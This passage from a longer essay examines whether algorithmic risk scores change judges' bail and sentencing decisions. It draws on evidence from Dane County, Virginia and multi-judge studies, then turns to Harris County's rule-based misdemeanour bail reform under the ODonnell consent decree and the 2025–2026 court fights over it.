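| Formula recommended cash bail | 344 (36.5%) | 335 (35.3%) |
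| Judge set cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail despite a recommended signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended it | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |

Judges set cash bail about equally often with and without the report. They agreed with the recommendation in roughly 70 percent of cases even when they had not seen it, and seeing it raised that figure by less than six percentage points. The last two rows suggest that the total barely changed because two opposite shifts nearly cancelled out. Judges who saw the report demanded cash slightly less often when the formula recommended a signature bond, which spared about 21 people, and more often when it recommended cash, which affected about 28.

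Ben-Michael and colleagues lacked the same information as the New York researchers when they tested whether decisions became more accurate. In their analysis, a false positive is a person who received cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and nobody can observe what that person would have done. Random assignment still lets them measure the change in false positives. Suppose each half of a trial contains 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number, X, are harmless. Judges give signature bonds to 600 harmless people without the report and to 620 with it. The false positives are then X − 600 in the first half and X − 620 in the second. Because people were assigned at random, X is about the same in both halves, so the report prevented about 20 false positives, whatever X is.

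In the actual data, the report did not significantly improve the judges' classifications. If the county had followed the tool's recommendations alone, it would have made significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crime than the judges did, particularly false positives. It would also have imposed cash bail on 36 percent of defendants instead of 25 percent. A large language model used in place of the judge also did worse, but the model dates from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

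Cash bail is also an imperfect measure of detention. Some defendants paid it and went home, while others with signature bonds stayed in jail because another authority, such as immigration officials, wanted them held. The trial took place in a single county. It had enough cases to rule out a large change in the share of defendants receiving cash bail, but an increase or decrease of as much as four percentage points remains plausible.

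The experiment's design may have affected how judges responded to the score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County records to simulate how judges' reactions to a score could depend on how an experiment presents it. For example, a judge who sees the report in half of all cases may never form a habit of using it. Such behaviour is built into the simulation, which therefore cannot show that Dane County's judges behaved that way, but it is a reason to be careful about applying the experiment's result to a court where every file contains a score.

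### Virginia's plan to divert low-risk offenders

Virginia introduced a risk score at sentencing in the early 2000s, explicitly to send fewer people to prison. Its sentencing guidelines began to recommend alternatives to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders with low scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) examined whether judges followed these recommendations and what effects the change had.

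The scores did influence sentences. The guidelines recommended diversion for people whose scores fell just below the cutoff, but not for those just above it, who were almost identical on paper. People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges still diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended it.

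A gap in imprisonment rates at the cutoff does not show that total imprisonment fell. If judges imprisoned 50 of 100 low-risk offenders and 50 of 100 high-risk offenders before a reform, and 47 and 53 after it, the two rates would now differ by six percentage points, but the total would be the same. Something like this happened in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for the assessment with those who were not, before and after the change, and found no net effect on the incarceration rate or sentence length. Judges had shifted time in custody from people with low scores to people with high ones.

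If the scores had improved the judges' predictions, this reshuffling should at least have reduced reoffending, because riskier people now served a larger share of the time in custody. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of such a reduction. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

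The treatment of young offenders explains much of this. Like COMPAS, the tool counts youth as a sign of higher risk, but judges have long seen it as a reason for leniency. Virginia's judges were often lenient with offenders under 23 despite their high scores. Even so, the tool raised this group's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12 percent, relative to older offenders. If judges had followed every recommendation, these relative increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 percent.

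A judge who spares a high-risk 19-year-old has made a mistake if only prediction matters, but may not have if the sentence should reflect what the defendant deserves. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research, including the New York simulation, may therefore have overestimated how badly judges predict. Kleinberg and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. Judges setting bail under New York law had a much narrower question to decide than sentencing judges do, and the estimated gains remained after checks for some other considerations, such as a reluctance to jail people with jobs or spouses. But Stevenson and Doleac expect that judges who set bail are also unwilling to jail teenagers, whatever they are legally supposed to consider.

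Stevenson and Doleac tested two other explanations. One was that prison made high-risk offenders more likely to reoffend later, cancelling out the crimes it prevented while they were inside. The data did not support this, since incarceration was linked to less reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the score was too weak a predictor. Even a new model that Stevenson and Doleac built under ideal conditions explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. Both that model and the official score could still sort many offenders into groups with different risks, but it is unclear how much of this the judges already knew.

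Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences for people with high scores, yet incarceration and average sentences for sex offenders fell after its introduction. Judges gave longer sentences to people above the cutoff, but the reductions for people below it were larger overall. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they faced worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffended than for holding someone who would not have. A low score may have protected them from criticism, as Albright suggests happened in Kentucky. Under the sixth premise, this would be a success if the shorter sentences went to people who were harmless, but Stevenson and Doleac could not measure reoffending because most sex offenders remained in custody throughout the follow-up period.

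Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that the nonviolent tool changed racial disparities, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same score. A formula that treats two people identically can still lead to unequal sentences if judges choose when to depart from it.

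### Judges who override the score

Departures from the recommendation were common in all three places. In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan argue that the debate over risk assessment has neglected how judges use it in practice. They cite a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations up to 66 percent of the time. An override may account for something important that the formula leaves out, or it may bring back the errors the formula was supposed to remove.

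Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tried to separate these possibilities in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), a study of 62 bail judges. A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends will see less misconduct simply because fewer defendants are free, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 70 percent the algorithm rated safest.

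About nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm. The rest did better, so at least some judges know things about defendants that a score leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the researchers then collected details from case files that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. A tenth of 62 judges is only about six people, so this description of the better judges is tentative.

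These results differ from those in Dane County, where judges did better than the tool, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang held the release rate constant, whereas the Dane County analysis compared the judges with a formula that recommended cash bail far more often than they set it. A harsh cutoff produces many false positives even when the scores rank people well. The Dane County trial is therefore strong evidence against that county's recommendations but weaker evidence against the PSA's ranking of defendants. Differences between the tools and courts could also explain some of the contrast.

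For a harmless defendant, whether judges override the tool towards leniency or harshness matters more than how good their overrides are on average. If most judges override a recommendation to release, as in Kentucky, better discretion would mean fewer overrides and less jail. In Dane County, most overrides were towards leniency, so a judge who deferred more to the tool would have required cash bail from more people.

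### A better score and an unchanged decision

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this literature in 2026 and concluded that risk assessments have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They distinguish three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how its advice affects judges' decisions. They compare these to the phases of drug testing, where success in one phase does not guarantee success in the next.

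The most favourable evidence in the review comes from a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration after courts adopted risk assessment. In a court that jailed 40 percent of defendants, this would mean jailing about 30 percent instead, a substantial change, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. A county often introduces a risk score as part of a wider effort to reduce its jail population, and in a simple comparison over time the whole reduction will appear to come from the score. The Dane County trial, which avoids that problem, found no such reduction.

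Laboratory experiments also found weak responses to algorithmic advice. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases. In another, the advice made predictions more accurate, but participants still did worse than the algorithm alone. Such experiments mostly use members of the public, who don't have to face a defendant or local press coverage.

Lawyers have feared automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's advice without thinking. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too much on scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence shrank over time. This gives critics some comfort but disappoints reformers, since a score that judges rarely defer to can do little harm or good.

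A more accurate risk score reduces imprisonment only if it changes judges' decisions. For it to spare a harmless person from jail, the judge must have been about to detain that person, the new score must be low enough to call for release, and the judge must then change course. Improving the AUC affects only the second of these conditions. Judges would have released many defendants anyway, and they detain others despite a low score because they distrust it, fear the publicity or think the crime deserves prison regardless of risk.

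A harmless person with an unlucky record may also get a high score and go to jail because of it, as the Dane County figures suggest. Whether imprisonment falls overall depends on how many people avoid jail because of their scores and how many are jailed because of them.

### Whether poor use counts against the score

Ludwig and Mullainathan reply that criminal-justice algorithms fail because people build and deploy them badly, not because prediction is a mistake. Developers often overlook that judges have information and aims missing from the data. They also tend to design a tool as if it would make the decision, when its effect depends on how a person responds to it. Regulation gives those who build or buy the tools little incentive to do better. But these faults are easier to find and fix than those of human judgement, and Ludwig and Mullainathan think a well-designed tool could reduce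 both error and racial bias.

Both of them worked on the New York simulation, and their paper acknowledges funding for building a New York City algorithm, so they are not neutral. But their argument is sound within its limits. A drug that patients stop taking may still work for those who take it. Nobody has tested a tool as good as the New York algorithm in a randomised trial with judges, and the PSA is much simpler. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also say it is impossible to tell from the evidence whether a better tool would change the outcome.

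This argument is a better defense of the scores than of the sixth premise. The premise is a prediction about what judges will do, so their habit of ignoring scores is direct evidence against it, even if the fault isn't in the scores. A defender would have to revise the premise to say that more accurate scores would reduce needless imprisonment if courts acted on the scores.

Even the revised version needs another condition. If judges had always followed the recommendations, Kentucky would have released many more people, but Dane County would have put cash bail on about 200 more. In Virginia, according to a tentative simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, full compliance would have led to fewer and shorter terms of incarceration and slightly more reoffending, and young offenders would have fared worse relative to older ones. The effects differed in direction because the jurisdictions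 told judges to do different things at a given level of risk. Setting those instructions involves choosing how much weight to give each kind of error, as Philadelphia's administrators did. A county could adopt a more accurate score together with a stricter cutoff and jail more harmless people than before.

Stevenson and Doleac conclude that risk assessment is unlikely to be an effective way to carry out a reform unless judges face a real penalty for departing from its recommendations. Another option is to take some decisions away from judges, as Kentucky did with a programme that automatically released people without bail if they were arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43 percent, while missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests did not rise significantly.

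## Harris County: less detention by rule instead of by prediction

Kentucky's automatic release programme removed judges from the release decision in some low-level cases. Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston, did this on a larger scale after a federal lawsuit. Since 2019 it has released most people arrested for misdemeanours (lesser crimes, punishable in Texas by at most a year in jail) without requiring payment. Release depends on the charge and a few facts about the person's legal status. Before the change, pretrial staff could recommend release, but the officials who set bail often overrode them.

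### ODonnell v. Harris County

Maranda Lynn ODonnell was 22 when police arrested her in May 2016 for driving with a suspended licence. Her bail was $2,500. A bail bondsman will usually post bail for a fee of about a tenth of the amount, but she could not afford that either. She told the court that she had a four-year-old daughter, lived from one pay cheque to the next and feared losing her job. She also said that nobody had asked whether she could pay. She sued the county on behalf of everyone in her position.

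Judge Lee Rosenthal of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas heard eight days of evidence in 2017. The court's *Memorandum and Opinion Approving the Proposed Consent Decree and Settlement Agreement* (2019) summarises her findings. About 40 percent of people arrested for misdemeanours stayed in jail until their cases ended. In 88.9 percent of cases, hearing officers kept the bail amount already printed on the charging papers. The county also had no adequate basis for thinking that money bail was better than an unsecured promise at bringing people back to court or preventing new crimes.

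Rosenthal found that the county violated the constitutional right to due process by using unaffordable bail to detain people without a procedure for deciding whether they needed to be in jail. She also found that it violated their right to equal protection, because people who could pay went home while poorer people who posed similar risks stayed in jail. In 2018 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed that ODonnell was likely to win on both claims, but it narrowed the order, giving the county 48 hours instead of 24 to hold a bail hearing.

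A better risk score would not have cured either violation, because in most cases the hearing officers made no individual judgement.

In November 2018, 15 of the county's 16 misdemeanour judges lost re-election. Their successors dropped the pending appeal, adopted a new bail rule and negotiated a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces as its own order. Rosenthal approved the decree in November 2019 over the objections of the district attorney, police organisations, bail bondsmen and the state attorney general's office.

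### Who goes home and who gets a hearing

The rule requires the county to release everyone arrested for a misdemeanour as soon as practicable, on a personal bond (a promise to return, with nothing to pay in advance) or on other non-financial conditions. It excepts people who are:

- charged with domestic violence, breaching a protective order in a domestic violence case, or threatening a family or household member;
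- charged with assault;
- charged with a second or later offence of driving under the influence;
- charged with a new offence while on pretrial release;
- arrested on a warrant after a court revoked their bond or declared it forfeited;
- arrested while under community supervision, such as probation.

The county may still release these people, but it must give anyone it does not promptly release a hearing within 48 hours of arrest. At the hearing, a lawyer represents them, and they can present evidence and argue for release. The hearing officer may require money bail only after finding, by clear and convincing evidence, either that the person can pay it or that no milder condition would reasonably assure public safety or prevent flight. The person can then ask a judge to review the decision.

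The exceptions are themselves a rough prediction. Someone already on pretrial release who faces a new charge is presumably riskier to release than someone arrested for the first time, and the PSA also counts a pending charge. But the rule has no points or secret weights, so a defendant can read the list and see whether it applies, which Eric Loomis could not do with COMPAS. Its drawback is that it ignores nearly everything else about a person. Someone with a long record of theft who is no longer under supervision is released after another theft, while someone with a clean record who faces a first assault charge may wait two days for a hearing. That hearing also requires a prediction, because the officer must judge whether the person is likely to flee or hurt someone.

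A risk score only estimates the chance that someone will miss court, but the decree requires the county to try to lower that chance by sending text and telephone reminders, redesigning its written notices and letting people reschedule. At least once a week, judges hold an open session where someone who missed a date can come in and get a new one.

### How detention produces guilty pleas

Before the settlement, Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson used the county's records to study how detention affects a defendant's case. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (2017) covers about 380,000 misdemeanour cases from 2008 to 2013 and compares detained and released defendants, controlling for the charge, criminal history, demographics and bail amount. Detained defendants were 25 percent more likely to plead guilty and 43 percent more likely to be sentenced to jail,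 and their jail sentences were more than twice as long on average. Detention was also associated with 30 percent more new felony charges and 20 percent more new misdemeanour charges over the 18 months after the bail hearing.

People who cannot raise bail may differ from those who can in ways that court records don't show, such as having weaker cases. The researchers therefore used the timing of bail hearings within the week, which affects how easily relatives can find the money but should have little to do with guilt. This analysis also suggested that detention led to more convictions. The researchers estimated that releasing about 40,000 more people over the six years would have avoided some 5,900 convictions, or roughly 15 for every 100 people released.

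*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018), by Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang, examined more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, including people charged with felonies, and found an effect of similar size. Like the New York study, it relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. For borderline defendants, release within three days lowered the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mainly because guilty pleas fell by 11 points. The findings on crime are less favourable to release than those from Harris County. Released defendants were rearrested more often before their cases ended and less often afterwards, with no clear net effect. The evidence that detention increases guilty pleas is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases crime.

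Detention leads to extra guilty pleas because pleading guilty can get a defendant out of jail sooner than going to trial. Suppose an innocent woman has spent ten days in jail on a trespassing charge, and her trial is two months away. The prosecutor offers a sentence of ten days, already served. She can plead guilty and go home today with a criminal record, or refuse and spend two more months in jail, even if the jury then acquits her. If the county had released her, she could have refused the offer and waited for trial at home. Reagen Thomas, a defence lawyer who takes cases in a smaller Texas county that still relies on cash bail, writes that pleading guilty is "the fastest way out of a cell". Thomas (2026), in *In a Cash Bail System, Justice Depends on Your Bank Account*, describes a client with a severe intellectual disability who could not speak. A magistrate set his bail at $10,000 for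 a nonviolent misdemeanour, and he stayed in jail until Thomas learned of an earlier finding that he was incompetent and the prosecutor moved to dismiss the case.

ProPublica's *Busted* (2016) reported on more than 200 people in Harris County who pleaded guilty to drug possession before laboratory tests found no illegal drugs in the evidence. Many of those charges were felonies, and the cases do not isolate the effect of detention. Not every extra conviction in the two studies involves an innocent person. A guilty defendant who goes home may later escape conviction because a witness loses interest, and neither study can separate such cases from wrongful pleas. But even if only one in ten of the 5,900 convictions was wrongful, that would be 590 innocent people.

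This is the closest link between a mistaken bail decision and the false accusations that concerned Citron. Everyone at a bail hearing faces an accusation, and some of those accusations are false. Needless detention makes them so hard to answer that some people plead guilty to false accusations that a trial might have corrected. The effect is the same whether the detention resulted from a risk score, a judge's hunch or $2,500 the person couldn't afford. A cost ratio for bail should therefore count both the days in jail and some chance of a wrongful conviction as harms of a false positive.

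### Results after the reform

Two court-appointed monitors, the law professors Brandon Garrett and Sandra Guerra Thompson, have reported regularly on the decree since 2020. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Memorandum and Opinion* (2025) quotes their eighth report, which found that the county and its residents had saved "many millions of dollars", with "no increase in new offenses by persons arrested for misdemeanors". The plaintiffs' lawyers say the decree affects more than 40,000 people a year, according to Fife, Karakatsanis, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrected Emergency Application*. Civil Rights Corps' *Challenging the money bail system in Harris County*, also written from the plaintiffs' side, adds that convictions have fallen dramatically and that most cases now end in dismissal or acquittal. Convictions would fall if detention had been producing guilty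 pleas, but they would also fall if prosecutors were dropping sound cases, so the decline cannot show how many wrongful convictions the reform prevented.

Heaton, who had no role in monitoring the decree, studied the 2017 court order that began the reform. *The Effects of Misdemeanor Bail Reform* (2022) estimates that the order increased releases within 24 hours of arrest by 13 percent and reduced new prosecutions over the following three years by 6 percent. Convictions and jail sentences also fell.

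Critics say the reform has made the county more dangerous. In KTRH's *Harris County Misdemeanor Suspects Could Soon Be Held On Bond Again* (2026), the attorney Jared Woodfill cites a 2021 report by the district attorney's office as evidence of the reform's effect on crime. That report described a steep rise in new charges against people out on bond. Such a count depends heavily on how many people are on bond and for how long. If police bring new charges against 100 of 1,000 people on bond, the same rate among 2,000 people would produce 200 cases. Slow courts also raise the count by keeping people on bond longer, and Hurricane Harvey and the pandemic both delayed cases in Harris County.

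The monitors' finding is a better test because it covers everyone arrested for a misdemeanour, whether or not the county released them. But it relies on a comparison over years when the pandemic changed both crime and policing, and it cannot rule out that the reform raised offending while something else lowered it. The critics are also right that some released people commit crimes that jail would have prevented, as the results from Philadelphia and Miami suggest, and a stable overall rate is little comfort to the victims. Rosenthal conceded in 2019 that no bail system could guarantee that released defendants would stay out of trouble, or that it would detain only people who should be detained.

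### The attempt to end the decree

The main legal threat to the settlement is the argument that federal courts should not have heard the case. Under a doctrine called *Younger* abstention, federal courts generally stay out of pending state prosecutions. In 2023 the full Fifth Circuit applied it to a similar lawsuit against Dallas County and said that *ODonnell* did not belong in federal court either. That weakened *ODonnell* as a precedent, but the judges did not hold that jailing people because they are poor is constitutional.

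Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, asked Rosenthal in August 2025 to end the decree, citing the Dallas ruling and changes in state law. A 2021 law, Senate Bill 6, requires people accused of violent crimes to pay cash to get out of jail, and a 2025 law, Senate Bill 9, limits who can receive cheap or cashless bail. In October Rosenthal let Paxton argue about the new laws but ruled that it was too late to raise abstention, because his office had followed the case for years without doing so. Four of the county's 16 misdemeanour judges then also asked her to end the decree, which the other 12 support.

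On 26 August 2026, in *In re Honorable Paula Goodhart*, two of three Fifth Circuit judges ordered Rosenthal to follow the Dallas ruling and to decide the abstention question well before the November election, in which some of the local judges' seats were at stake. The third judge, Stephen Higginson, objected that an appeals court should not run a trial judge's calendar. Woodfill expected local judges to regain the power to set bail in these cases.

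On 5 October 2026 Rosenthal refused to end the decree. She held that Paxton and the four judges had not acted "within a reasonable time", because their requests came years after the Dallas ruling (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*). In its *STATEMENT* (2026), the Harris County Public Defender's Office welcomed the decision and said that the release process protects both constitutional rights and public safety. Because Rosenthal based her ruling on the delay, it is not a new judgment that the reform works or that the old system was unconstitutional.

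### Misdemeanours only

The decree does not cover felony bail practices, which a separate lawsuit challenged. The decree's results are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a county released people accused of robbery or rape by rule. Even among misdemeanours, the rule excepts assault and domestic violence, so it applies automatically only where a mistaken release is likely to do the least harm. By the reasoning used for Philadelphia, the less harmful the crimes that detention would prevent, the higher the risk must be to make detention worthwhile. If hardly anyone charged with trespassing or driving without a licence reaches that level of risk, a county can release them all without ranking them. Someone still has to make a prediction about defendants like those in *Salerno*, who prosecutors say are too dangerous to release at all.

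Harris County also did not test its rule against a good risk score that officials had to follow. Such a score might have allowed the county to release as many people with fewer new crimes resulting, or identified some defendants excepted from the rule who could safely go home without a hearing.
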